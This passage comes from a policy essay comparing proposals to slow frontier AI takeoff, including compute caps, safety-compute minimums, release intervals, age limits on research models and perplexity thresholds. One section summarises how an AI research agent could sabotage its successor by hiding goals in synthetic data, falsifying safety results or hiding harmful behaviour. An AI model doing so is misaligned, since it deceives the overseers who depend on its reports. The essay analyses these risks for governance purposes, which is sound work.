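For these reasons, their draft treaty also bans research that brings superintelligence closer. They expect the ban to affect fairly few people, since perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands have the skills to contribute. *The Closing Window* (2026) similarly concludes that governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. It adds that rules aimed at human researchers would be far less effective once AI systems can do the research themselves. Claude's growing share of the work at Anthropic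 suggests that this is a near-term problem.

*The Closing Window* lists two other ways around a run cap. One is distributed training, which spreads a run over many sites so that no single data centre stands out. The other is inference scaling, in which a finished model uses more compute on each answer, for example by reasoning for longer. This can improve results without more training, so a limit on training does not cover it.

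A developer could also split one long run into several short ones on the same model. The draft by Scher and colleagues defines a training run without specifying whether compute from successive runs is added together. Inspectors could refuse to approve a suspicious series, but only if each run was above 10²² FLOP.

### A ceiling on all research

felipecalerof would limit the total instead. Each company could use only so much research compute in a year, measured in FLOP and summed over everything it does to improve its models, failed runs included. A limit in dollars would loosen whenever chips got cheaper, and one in chip-hours would favour whoever had the newest chips. Outside services count as well if they benefit the company's research, so it could not escape the limit by paying for a rival's model to do the work.

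A progressive tax applies below this hard cap. It starts above the level that small companies reach, and the rate on each additional FLOP rises as a company approaches the cap. A cap on single runs serves as a backstop. Without it, a company with OpenAI's 2024 budget could cancel all its experiments and make its final run ten times larger with the same total research compute.

The run cap also works faster, because it affects the next model, while a cut in experiments mostly affects models that are a year or more away. It is also harder to evade by mislabelling, because one enormous run is harder to pass off as serving customers than thousands of small experiments are.

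The final element is a higher cap for companies that present an approved safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that something is safe enough to go ahead. Here the company would have to show that it can manage faster progress. Developers want more research compute, so this would give them a commercial reason to invest in safety research. But the cap would also loosen whenever a regulator accepted a poor argument.

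felipecalerof suggests no figures for the cap, the tax or the reward, so the size of the slowdown is open. If experiments are the bottleneck for algorithmic progress, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, a limit on all research compute would slow progress far more than one on final runs.

Whether felipecalerof prefers a cap or a tax depends on how harm grows with compute. Suppose a model from a run above 10²⁷ FLOP might escape human control, while anything smaller is harmless. The regulator then wants no runs above that threshold, and a cap bans them directly. With a tax, the regulator would have to guess a rate high enough to deter every company. A rate slightly too low could be disastrous, and one much too high would work like a cap.

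Many social harms grow gradually, because each increase in capability gives people a bit more to adapt to. These harms have no clear threshold at which to set a cap, so any cap would stop some valuable research just above it while allowing worthless research just below. A tax lets companies continue any research worth more to them than the extra cost. It also limits the economic damage if the regulator misjudges the situation, since a company can always pay, whereas a cap set far too low could ruin the industry. The tax revenue can also help people adapt.

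But a tax gets weaker over time. Suppose it doubles the price of research compute, and an experiment worth one and a half times its untaxed cost is no longer worth running. If a better algorithm doubles the value of that experiment the following year, the company will run it and pay the tax. felipecalerof partly welcomes this because it relieves some of the pressure that builds up under a fixed cap, but the regulator has to keep raising the rate to maintain the same slowdown.

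A worse problem for anyone mainly worried about a takeoff is that companies may be willing to pay most for research that accelerates further research, which is the kind a slowdown is meant to limit, so the tax needs the cap above it. felipecalerof also doubts that tradable permits, as used for carbon emissions, would suit AI, because a FLOP in a frontier laboratory's research is more dangerous than one in a start-up, whereas a tonne of carbon does the same damage wherever it comes from.

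To address unemployment, felipecalerof proposes a separate tax on running AI, with higher rates for more capable models. How fast people lose their jobs depends mainly on how widely employers use AI, and a limit on research affects that only indirectly.

A limit per company gives companies a reason to split. If each company may use 100 units of research compute, one that splits in two may use 200. To prevent this, the regulator would have to add up the use of related companies, and it isn't always clear which ones are related. For example, a start-up might be legally independent but get its chips and money from a large developer and share its findings in return.

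A fixed cap also affects only the companies that reach it. Suppose the leader uses 200 units and a follower uses 60. Under a cap of 100, the leader loses half its research compute while the follower can still grow by two thirds. The follower catches up, and after a few years several companies may have models of similar strength instead of one company leading. felipecalerof acknowledges that this makes some kinds of risk worse. Misuse is an example, because with more companies at the frontier, there are more places to steal a dangerous model from.

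A cap on each company also doesn't limit the whole field. Ten companies using 100 units of compute each may discover as much as five using 200, and they learn from each other's publications and former employees. felipecalerof concedes that a field-wide cap might be necessary as well. Somebody would then have to divide the total among competing companies, and each would have strong reasons to lobby for a larger share.

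### Minimum shares for customers and safety

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed requiring each frontier company in the United States to devote at least, say, 70% of its compute to running models for outside customers and 25% to safety research that it publishes. The remaining 5% or so would have to cover all work on making models more capable, including experiments, training and the AI systems that help with both. The company could use that share for one big run or for thousands of small experiments. The group is confident that aggressive measures of this kind should begin roughly when AI fully automates software engineering, and some of its members would start now.

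A company gains nothing by splitting in two under this rule, because both halves have to meet the same percentages. The rule also affects leaders and followers in the same proportion, so the leader keeps its advantage as long as it has more chips.

The percentages are examples. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the proposal, discussed a different split, with 80% of compute for serving customers and 20% for research and development. If all of that 20% went to capability research, it would be four times the share the August proposal leaves for it.

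All these splits are far from present practice. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) uses Anthropic's published accounts to estimate that paying customers received at most 27% to 38% of the company's compute spending. A 70% minimum would therefore require Anthropic to at least roughly double that share. Anthropic reports that demand for its compute has historically exceeded supply, so it could probably sell a good part of the added compute. But it warns investors that it may end up with infrastructure poorly suited to its needs, which could happen with chips set up for training. Any compute that customers didn't want even at a lower price would have to stand idle.

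Most of the slowdown comes from the inference minimum. Gan assumes for his calculations that a developer starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% in serving customers. Without an inference minimum, this developer could meet a 25% safety minimum by moving 20 percentage points from customers to safety research, and its models would improve as fast as before. The AI Futures Project points out that a high enough safety minimum could slow progress on its own. For this developer, it would have to be above 50%.

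More safety research may make AI progress much safer even if progress continues at full speed. In Gan's model, a developer can take all the resources for additional safety work from those used to serve customers, and do most of the work early, when it protects against all later dangers. This lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without delaying any new capability. The 75% is an illustrative figure from the AI Futures Project, and Gan had to assume how productive safety research is, so the result only shows that a minimum for safety research may be worth having even if it doesn't slow AI progress.

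### Why publish the safety research

To enforce a rule that reserves compute for safety research, regulators need a way to recognise that research. The AI Futures Project expects them to find this very hard. Companies know much more about their projects than any inspector, and most projects probably mix safety research with other work.

The group therefore suggests checking whether the company has published the work instead of judging its purpose. A company that used its safety compute to develop a better training method would pay the full cost and then have to give the method to all its competitors, so it would do better to save such projects for its own 5%. An inspector could also spot a flagrant violation by reading what the company publishes.

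However, publication can make the safety research worse. The most useful experiments may need the company's latest models and training code, which it doesn't want rivals to see, so researchers may work with outdated substitutes. The AI Futures Project would start with a minimum of only 5%, low enough that little would be lost if companies used it all for capability research. Companies would publish all results and, by default, all code, with agreed exceptions such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask outside auditors for further redactions, and the auditors would make sure that any capability gains were still made public. If this produced useful safety research without too much capability progress, the minimum could rise to 25%. Companies could also donate the compute to nonprofits that work on AI safety.

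The incentive works on each company separately. It does not prevent capability gains that come from honest safety research, and publication spreads these to every developer, including those abroad. To allow for this, the group assumes in its modelling that the 25% advances capabilities as much as another 5% of capability research would. This assumption is a guess, and it doubles the compute that effectively goes into capabilities.

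The group also describes an alternative that doesn't require publication. Auditors would check that the compute goes to safety research and estimate how much the company would gain by using the findings in its frontier models. The regulator would then adjust the minimum accordingly. This would protect secrets but require the kind of judgement that publication was supposed to avoid.

There is a precedent for reserving compute without either safeguard. Gan notes that OpenAI promised in 2023 to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence, over four years. The team responsible for that work no longer exists. The promise also covered a fixed amount of compute, which became a shrinking share of the total as OpenAI bought more chips.

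### From 70% to 100%

If the inference minimum rises to 100%, a company may use its compute only to serve customers. Chips that customers don't need must stand idle rather than run experiments or training, so this amounts to a full halt. The AI Futures Project recommends it as a stopgap that the government could introduce quickly, until it has the auditors and measurements for something more refined. It is simpler to enforce than a partial minimum because nobody has to work out percentages or decide what counts as safety research. It also stops safety research that needs compute, unless the regulator makes an exception, which would require it to decide what counts as safety research after all.

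The rule could still allow two kinds of progress. A company that expected it could generate large amounts of training data beforehand and save it. Its engineers could also keep finding ways to run existing models with less compute, so each chip could do more once the halt ended.

Whatever the percentage, a company might get its customers to do research for it. It could sell inference to another firm, which would use the model to write synthetic data or attempt reinforcement learning tasks, and then buy back the graded results. This would nominally be external inference. The company could also train on its conversations with ordinary customers. The AI Futures Project would have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data and not to train on anything they keep from serving customers. A customer that is an AI developer is a harder case, since it can use the model for its own research and doesn't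 need to send anything back. felipecalerof proposes counting outside services towards research compute, which would cover this case.

### A constant share of a growing stock

A cap set as a percentage of compute limits research less as a company buys more chips. In Gan's example, compute doubles every six months, as Anthropic's spending on compute did between mid-2025 and mid-2026. After 20 months the company has ten times as much compute, and 5% of that equals the 50% it used for capability research at the start.

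Gan calculates what this does to a takeoff that would last 18 months at full speed, from the full automation of software engineering to an AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. He assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of its compute. A fixed share of the chips then yields research capacity that doubles every 12 months. The full-speed developer accumulates 2^(18/12) − 1 = 1.83 units of this capacity by the end. A slowed developer has to accumulate the same amount at a fraction m of the rate, so it finishes after t months, where

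m × (2^(t/12) − 1) = 1.83, with m = √(research share / 50%)

If the developer halves its research share to 25%, m is 0.71 and t is 22.1, a delay of only 4.1 months.

Gan's companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), has the full-speed developer take about 15 months to get halfway up the capability scale and only about 3 more to finish, because better models speed up the research. The same equations give the times for other limits:

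| Compute for capability research | First half of the scale | Second half | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of all chips (full speed) | 15.1 months | 2.9 months | 18 months |
| 25% | 18.8 | 3.3 | 22.1 |
| 10% | 24.5 | 3.7 | 28.2 |
| 5% | 29.2 | 4.0 | 33.1 |
| Frozen at the starting amount | 24.0 | 7.6 | 31.7 |

The August proposal corresponds to the 5% row, or to the 10% row if its safety research leaks as much as the AI Futures Project assumes. It would add between 10 and 15 months to the takeoff. A 5% share adds 14 months to the first half of the scale and only one month to the second. Research starts at 32% of its full speed for a given level of capability and rises to 76% by the end, because the developer then has many more chips than the full-speed developer had at the same level.

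The AI Futures Project raises the same objection to its own proposal. Extra time is worth more late in a takeoff, because moving too fast is more dangerous then and the AI systems could help with safety research and governance. A constant share adds most of its time earlier, when the systems are less dangerous and less useful. The group sees one advantage in this. If a company can't protect its models from theft or copying, rivals will at least spend those extra months with access to weaker ones.

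The last row of the table shows a limit that puts more of the time in the second half of the scale, where it matters. A developer that may never use more research compute than it had at the beginning finishes almost as late as one restricted to 5%. It starts with ten times as much compute as the restricted developer, so it loses less time early on, and the second half of the scale takes it nearly eight months instead of four.

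These figures depend on Gan's assumptions, especially that the pace of research rises with the square root of compute. If it rose in direct proportion to compute, the 5% share would stretch the takeoff to 37 months, not much longer than before, while the freeze would stretch it to 61. If growth in chips were slower, a constant share would be more effective. The model also leaves out human researchers, whose work doesn't slow down when chips are short.

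A regulator could get the same effect as a freeze by lowering the permitted share as companies buy more chips. With compute doubling every six months, a share that began at 50% would have to fall to 25% after six months, 12.5% after a year and about 6% after a year and a half. The AI Futures Project would also adjust its minimums, but based on how fast capabilities are rising.

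## Longer intervals between models, and older models for research

Unlike a compute limit, which restricts what a developer can put into research, a timing rule lets the developer keep using all its chips but makes it wait. A regulator could require a minimum time between frontier models, or it could let developers finish models as often as they like but bar them from using each new one for AI research until it is, say, nine months old. Developers can also wait voluntarily, as Anthropic did when it postponed pretraining in 2026.

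### Three models instead of nine

A developer that finishes a frontier model every two months produces nine in 18 months. With a minimum iteration interval of six months, it produces three. Progress would probably slow by less than a factor of three, because researchers can mostly keep experimenting while they wait, and the next model includes everything they have found. It would slow threefold only if each model improved on the last by a fixed amount, however long the developer waited. That could happen if researchers had to study a finished model to find out what to fix next.

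If AI contributed nothing to the research, a longer interval would have very little downside. The model finished in month 18 would contain the same discoveries on either schedule. In the meantime, the newest model available to users would be three months old on average instead of one month.

The cost rises when models help to build their successors, because researchers then spend longer working with an outdated helper. Let A be the quality of a model as a researcher, on a scale where a model with twice the A does research twice as fast. Let τ be the number of months that a model would need to find enough improvements to double A. After an interval of T months, the next model has

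A(next) = A × (1 + T/τ)

Suppose τ is six months. On the two-month schedule, each model is 1.33 times as good as the last, and nine models multiply A by 13 over 18 months. On the six-month schedule, each model is twice as good as the last, and three models multiply A by 8 over the same period. Measured by the logarithm of A, progress on the six-month schedule is 80% as fast. If τ is three months, A grows by a factor of 99 on the two-month schedule and 27 on the six-month schedule, which is 72% as fast. This simple illustration leaves out human researchers and diminishing returns, but it shows that training a third as many models can slow progress by much less than a factor of three.

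Training time already sets a minimum interval between models. A rough note from the research organisation Forethought, *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), estimates how much this would slow the acceleration of AI progress. It assumes that once AI does all the research, software has to double in efficiency about five times before the pace of progress doubles. For the whole cycle to run twice as fast, training must also take half as long. Developers can achieve that by using a sixth doubling to train an equally good model in half the time, so the acceleration takes about 20% longer.

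The delay is much greater if automation arrives suddenly, while training runs still take 100 days. In one of Forethought's examples, the acceleration takes 16 months in this case instead of five. A legal minimum interval resembles this case more than the gradual one, because a developer can shorten its training runs but not the interval. Research may still speed up under the rule, but each new model would then be a larger improvement on the last.

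A developer can make the steps even larger by training for longer. If it fills a six-month interval with one run instead of stopping after two months, it uses three times the FLOP on the same chips. This adds about 7 points on Epoch AI's index, based on the earlier estimate that a tenfold increase in training compute adds about 15. The developer gets this gain only once, when it switches to longer runs, but the gain offsets part of the slowdown just when the rule takes effect.

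Developers don't normally train for as long as they can, because a rival that starts later will have better chips, better algorithms and perhaps more money. *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”* lists estimates of the longest worthwhile run, including 5.4 months if hardware, algorithms and budgets all keep improving, and 42.6 months if only hardware does. The post disputes several assumptions of the model behind these figures. If the figures are even roughly right, though, a developer would willingly train for most of a six-month interval, and anything else that slowed algorithmic progress or spending growth would make longer runs more attractive.

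A minimum interval between models gives evaluators more time to test each one, but it also makes testing harder because each model is a larger step from the last. Evaluators design their tests using existing models, and those tests are more likely to miss something in a model that is far ahead of its predecessor.

### Counting the weeks between releases

*What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes an agreement under which each laboratory would wait a minimum time between its frontier releases. A frontier release is the first public deployment of a model above an agreed level of capability or compute, so minor updates don't count. Each laboratory would begin by delaying its next release by two weeks. The minimum would then grow by two weeks after each release, up to a ceiling of perhaps 12 or 24 weeks. Laboratories would use the extra time for outside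 red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and for publishing summaries of the risks, which would also help show that they were not simply a cartel holding back products.

The post puts the current interval between models at four to six weeks. Starting from six, the intervals would grow to 8, 10, 12 weeks and so on. In 18 months, a laboratory would release six models instead of 13, and the first 24-week interval would begin only after more than two years. This is very slow for anyone who expects a takeoff to last 18 months, but the gradual start is meant to make the agreement easier to accept. No laboratory gives up much of its relative position at any step, and if an outsider races ahead, the members can shorten the intervals again. The post compares this with nuclear arms control, where New START gave the United States and Russia seven years to get down to its limits.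 The post also predicts that Chinese developers would be interested, because they are perhaps three to six months behind and a few weeks' delay would matter relatively little to them.

The main attraction is that release dates are easy to observe. Outside groups could check compliance from public announcements, without access to data centres or trade secrets, and the agreement might not need a government. According to the post, members of the agreement would still need capability or compute thresholds to decide which releases count. Otherwise a laboratory could call a new model a minor update.

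But by the time a model becomes public, its developer has already used it internally for weeks or months. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyberattack skills, was available inside the company for at least six weeks before it was announced, according to Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). A laboratory could therefore keep to every public date in the agreement while training and using new models as fast as before.

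A minimum interval between training runs would limit development directly, but training dates, unlike release dates, aren't public. Inspectors could probably date a big pretraining run, but a developer can stop and restart reinforcement learning on the same model all year. The rule would therefore have to specify how much further training makes a model count as new.

*Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation* proposes putting the whole industry on one calendar and limiting how much training runs can grow each year. Every 1 January, a regulator would raise the maximum size of a training run. Companies would register their plans beforehand, including how they expect the model to behave and what would make them stop the run. The regulator would treat all models submitted by 30 June as if they had arrived together, test them for up to six months, and on 31 December approve those that passed.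 Safety researchers would then have a year to study them. If no model passed, the regulator would delay the next increase.

A common deadline removes one reason to hurry, because a company that cut corners to finish in a month would gain nothing over one that took until June. Under the LessWrong protocol, each laboratory still has a reason to release as soon as its own interval ends. The size limit also prevents a company from using the whole interval for one enormous training run.

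Neither calendar limits improvements in algorithms. *Rolling Thresholds* acknowledges this and says that limits on size might encourage companies to look for sudden algorithmic leaps. A commenter on the post adds that a company that made such a leap could use the resulting model internally without submitting it for approval. Whether a calendar slows a takeoff therefore depends largely on what companies are allowed to do with unreleased models.

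### Only models at least nine months old

The AI Futures Project proposes a rule that only AI models that finished training at least a set number of months ago, perhaps nine, could conduct or assist AI research. Companies could still train new models and sell them immediately.

To see how much this would slow progress, let research speed depend on the model of L months ago:

dA/dt = A(t − L)/τ

A and τ mean the same as before. With no delay, each improvement goes to work immediately, and A grows at the rate 1/τ. With a delay, A eventually settles into steady growth at a lower rate r. Substituting A = e^(rt) into the equation gives

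rτ = e^(−rL)

The product rτ is the delayed growth rate as a share of the undelayed one. For L = 9 and τ = 6, it is 0.48, so growth under the rule is about half as fast. The product also equals the ratio of the nine-month-old model's quality to the newest model's, which is why research runs at about half speed. The table repeats the calculation for faster and slower takeoffs.

| τ | A doubles every, without the rule | Pace left under a nine-month rule | A doubles every, under the rule |
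|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 17 months | 75% | 22 months |
| 12 months | 8.3 months | 63% | 13 months |
| 6 months | 4.2 months | 48% | 8.6 months |
| 3 months | 2.1 months | 35% | 5.9 months |

The faster AI improves, the further behind a nine-month-old model is, and the more the rule slows research. Going from τ = 6 to τ = 3 doubles the pace of an unrestricted takeoff but raises the restricted pace by only about 45%. Because the slowdown adjusts by itself, a regulator doesn't need to know in advance how fast a takeoff will be. The AI Futures Project also sees a political advantage, because people who doubt that AI can rapidly improve itself have less reason to oppose a rule they expect to change little.

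These percentages somewhat overstate the effect. Even without a rule, researchers have to wait for a training run to finish before they can use what went into it. If that takes three months, the rule lengthens the delay from three months to 12, which leaves 61% of the pace at τ = 6 and 53% at τ = 3.

Human researchers also reduce the slowdown, particularly early on. Suppose τ is 6 and the rule takes effect in the middle of unrestricted growth. The company must go back to models 22% as good as its current ones. If AI was doing a fifth of the research, overall research slows to 84% of its former speed. If AI was doing four fifths, it slows to 38%. This fits the AI Futures Project's more detailed simulation, in which the age rule allowed faster progress than compute minimums at low levels of capability and slower progress at high levels, where extra time is worth more.

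### What the waiting period is good for

The rule also postpones the point at which a model could sabotage its successor. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways an AI research agent with goals of its own might do this. It could hide dangerous goals in the synthetic data used to train the next model, falsify the results of safety experiments, or fail to report harmful behaviour when grading another model. Under the age rule, an agent skilled enough to do this undetected could not work on any successor for nine months, which would give evaluators time to examine it. But if the agent behaved well until the wait was over, the rule would only have delayed the danger.

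Companies would probably release models before using them for research, the reverse of what they do now. AI Futures Project's *Beware delaying public deployment* explains why the order might matter. A model used for research helps determine the goals of the next one, so by the time a company is deciding whether to release a model that could take over, it may be too late to intervene. If the public sees a model first, outsiders can discover what it can do and governments can react before it is used to develop its successor. According to the post, Anthropic first deployed a version of Mythos internally on 24 February 2026. A nine-month rule counted from that date would have kept it out of research until late November.

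The rule doesn't require a release, but a company that can't use a new model for research has more reason to earn money from it. Earlier releases would also help competitors, who could use the model for their own research or train on its output. The post describes this as plausibly the biggest downside of public deployment. An American age rule would make the problem worse in one respect, because a Chinese developer with access to Anthropic's latest public model could use it for AI research nine months before Anthropic could.

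In posts that Willison (2026) quotes, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard says that the laboratory with the top-ranked model should not use it for frontier research, while everyone else should be able to use it. Howard opposes slowing AI down, but argues that people who want a slowdown ought to accept this rule. He claims that the frontier would then, by definition, not advance. But the second-placed laboratory could use the leader's model to build a better one, and the two might then take turns overtaking each other. The rule would do more to prevent one company from getting far ahead than to slow the field.

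*Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* proposes a rule with a similar aim. A laboratory would have to offer a model to researchers at rival laboratories as soon as it used the model internally. Building a model that is good at AI research would then bring no special advantage, so companies would probably invest less in it. According to the essay, the rule would probably speed up the field at first, because companies that are behind would get better tools. The age rule, by contrast, slows every company it covers, including those that would rather race.

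### Deciding what counts as research, and how old a model is

To enforce the age rule, an auditor has to recognise when a model is helping with AI research. Anthropic faced this problem in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that made the model less useful for developing frontier language models. According to documentation quoted by Willison, the safeguards covered requests on topics such as pretraining pipelines and AI chip design, and would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Users would not be told when the safeguards were active. Futurism reports that Anthropic apologised after a backlash and made the safeguards visible.

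The category was fairly narrow and, as *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* points out, covered less than AI research and development as a whole. But mkotlikov argues in *Fable 5 Considered Harmful* that no classifier could apply it cleanly. A pretraining pipeline is made of ordinary parts, such as code that loads data and divides work among chips, and this code looks much the same whether someone is training a frontier model or a small one for their own product.

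An auditor inside a frontier company has an easier job in some ways, because they can see who is asking, which project the code belongs to and where it will run. But much more of the work is borderline. An engineer might ask the newest model to repair a network that carries both customer traffic and experiments, or to improve software that the research and product teams share. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to judge these cases with some practice. A cruder rule could keep new models away from research staff and research chips altogether, which would be easier to check but would also block harmless uses.

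Rules that reserve research for older models need to treat synthetic data carefully. If the newest model may write training data for the next one, it can pass on much of its ability without officially being used for research. A ban on that must still allow reinforcement learning, which also trains a model on its own output. A rule against help from any model under nine months old, if read literally, would forbid reinforcement learning too and so stop most further training.

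Safety work needs exceptions, because an old model may be too weak to test or monitor a new one. The AI Futures Project would ideally allow newer models for testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop these exceptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to game. One option it suggests is to let companies do AI-assisted safety research only with the compute reserved for published safety work.

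An exception would also give a new model the chance to falsify the safety experiments it helps with, which is one of the routes to sabotage that Clymer and colleagues describe. They advise developers not to rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust those systems. The least risky exception would therefore let a new model look for faults in other models, while people or older models checked its findings. If the new model found no faults, that would be only weak evidence that the other models had none.

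A model's age is also hard to define. One reader of the AI Futures Project's proposal objected in a comment that it would be hard to say when training ends. Suppose a company takes a model from last year and gives it three months of reinforcement learning with the latest methods. If this doesn't reset the model's age, the company can keep improving an "old" model indefinitely. If every change resets it, fixing a safety fault takes the model out of research for nine months, which gives the company a reason not to fix it. A regulator could reset the age only after a certain amount of further training, but even a little training with a new method can sometimes make a model much more capable.

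Models that keep learning while people use them would make this worse, because they would have no single completion date. Lawfare, which covers law and national security, warns that if models adapt to individual users, there could be at least as many models as users, and a pre-release audit would soon be out of date.

The same reader worries that capabilities would build up without real-world feedback on alignment, meaning whether a model's goals are the ones its developers intended. Public use would supply some of this feedback, but it would not show how a model behaves when it has access to a company's training code. A company would learn that only after nine months, when the model already had more capable successors. The AI Futures Project accepts that internal use can help a developer assess a model's alignment, but would prefer to learn from settings where less is at stake than in AI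 research.

Outsiders can't check any of this from public announcements. *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* says that verifying rules on internal use takes far more technical capacity than the US government has. The AI Futures Project would rely on auditors with extensive access inside each company. Another commenter replies that METR's access to Anthropic is the only example so far of an outside group having access like an employee's, and that it is voluntary. The commenter adds that a company could withdraw such access once an audit threatened to delay its training.

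Even with perfect enforcement, a company can make an old model a better researcher by giving it better tools, letting it reason for longer or running more copies of it. If compute doubles every six months, then after nine months the company has enough chips to run 2.8 times as many copies. Forethought warns that improvements of this kind could allow a very fast takeoff without any retraining. The AI Futures Project mentions the alternative of limiting the measured capability of the models used for research instead of their age, but considers it more complicated.

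## Speed limits tied to measured capability or risk

Rules about compute, intervals and the age of models all restrict the inputs to AI research. People fear how capable the models become and how much damage they could do, but the inputs become worse predictors of both as algorithms and tools improve.

A regulator could limit a model's capability or danger instead of its training compute. Companies could use as much compute as they liked until their models reached an agreed score or exceeded an agreed level of danger. Such a limit doesn't loosen when researchers find a better algorithm. But somebody has to measure capability or danger, and companies have reasons to make the measurements come out low.

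### A shared limit on perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), made the most specific proposal for a score. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, he disclosed figures on OpenAI's pretraining that developers normally keep secret and argued that the industry should base shared safety standards on them. In September, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, he had already argued that no laboratory had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed.

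Perplexity measures how much a text surprises a language model. The developer keeps some text out of the training data, and the trained model then reads it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. If N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next at step i, then

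log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. A perfect predictor gives each correct token a probability of 1, so its perplexity is 1, the lowest possible value (ZeroEntropy, *Perplexity*).

Some press coverage therefore gives impossible numbers. For example, Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026) defines perplexity and then puts GPT-4's score at 0.91, although perplexity cannot be lower than 1. Pachocki's figures are log-perplexities, also called cross-entropy loss, which can be as low as zero. The table converts them.

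| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI saw at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 2.1 | Answers to open mathematics problems |
| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown |

The third column assumes natural logarithms, as in the formula. With base-2 logarithms, which some researchers use, the perplexities would run from 2.0 down to 1.6. Even small differences add up over a long text. With natural logarithms, the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model assigns to the correct token rises from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the later model.

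OpenAI didn't know in advance which abilities would appear at which score. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* reports that Pachocki expects more abilities to appear between scores of 0.68 and 0.70, but he can't say what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them. He also thinks AI could find many improvements to pretraining as soon as 2027, too fast for monitoring to keep up.

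He therefore wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and on what they must achieve before going past it. One requirement would be a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or software look for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Later limits would each have their own conditions. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* notes that he named neither the first limit nor a starting date.

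If the limit were 0.70, a company at 0.76 could continue at full speed until it reached 0.70. It would then have to stop improving its pretraining until the monitoring work was finished. The proposal is therefore more like a conditional halt to one stage of development than a speed limit.

A limit on loss, unlike a cap on FLOP, covers chips and algorithms together, because improvements in either lower the loss. Developers also track loss throughout pretraining, so they could stop a run just before the limit, whereas many capability tests need a nearly finished model. An employee of METR who posts as Tenobrus considered perplexity a much better measure than compute, because efficiency gains account for so much of the recent acceleration, but was not sure that it was exactly the right one.

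### What the score misses

According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), Pachocki concedes that the metric has several weaknesses: developers use different training and test data, perplexity doesn't correspond directly to useful tasks, step-by-step reasoning makes models more capable without lowering perplexity, and nobody knows the lowest achievable value.

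The most serious problem with a log-perplexity limit is that reasoning can make a model more capable without changing its score much. In Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have nearly the same score. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from further training and the shift to reasoning models. If developers had agreed in 2023 to a limit slightly below GPT-4's log-perplexity, GPT-5.2 would probably have been within it. Pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, so a limit set today would restrict more, but companies could still get around it by focusing on reinforcement learning.

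Comparing scores between companies is also difficult. Lambert warns in *Perplexity of a probability distribution* that a developer can lower perplexity just by changing the vocabulary, the list of tokens into which it divides text. Changing the vocabulary can also raise perplexity. Suppose a model's log-perplexity is 0.75 on a file of 1,200 tokens, for a total of 900. If the developer merges common pairs of tokens so that the file has only 1,000, an equally good model scores 0.90, about the same as GPT-4. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve this.

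Differences in training data are harder to correct for. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* explains that OpenAI measured its models on a fixed sample of its own program code. A model trained mainly on code will do better on such a test than one that is just as capable overall but has seen less code. Rivals also can't use OpenAI's private code, and a public test file would soon end up in somebody's training data. A common limit would probably require an outside body to keep a secret test set.

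Even OpenAI's trend may not be reliable. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that OpenAI's measurement method may explain the shape of its curve. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data. The company also changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for that.

An average over tokens also hides rare mistakes. A model might copy a 10,000-token file with near certainty except for one digit, where it gives the correct digit a probability of only 1%. Its log-perplexity would be below 0.0005, though a wrong digit could ruin the result. A company may make a model far more useful by fixing such errors while barely changing its score.

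It is hard to judge how much a drop in loss matters when the lowest achievable loss is unknown. Loss on real code can't fall to zero, because no model can perfectly predict what name a programmer will choose for a variable. If the lowest achievable loss is 0.60, going from 0.70 to 0.68 removes a fifth of the avoidable loss, but if it is 0.30, the same drop removes only a twentieth.

thezvi would still like every frontier developer to publish its scores, even if nobody can compare them at first, because the trend within one family of models would show whether pretraining was speeding up. A shared limit needs comparable scores, though, since each company has to believe that a score of 0.70 means the same thing at its rivals.

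### Amodei's principles and OpenAI's statement

On 30 November, eight days after Pachocki's essay, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each published a position. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined five principles for a law on frontier AI: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Recursive self-improvement means that an AI system designs and builds its successor without human involvement, and the successor then does the same. American legislation had largely stalled, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expected this to change when the Democrats took control of Congress in January.

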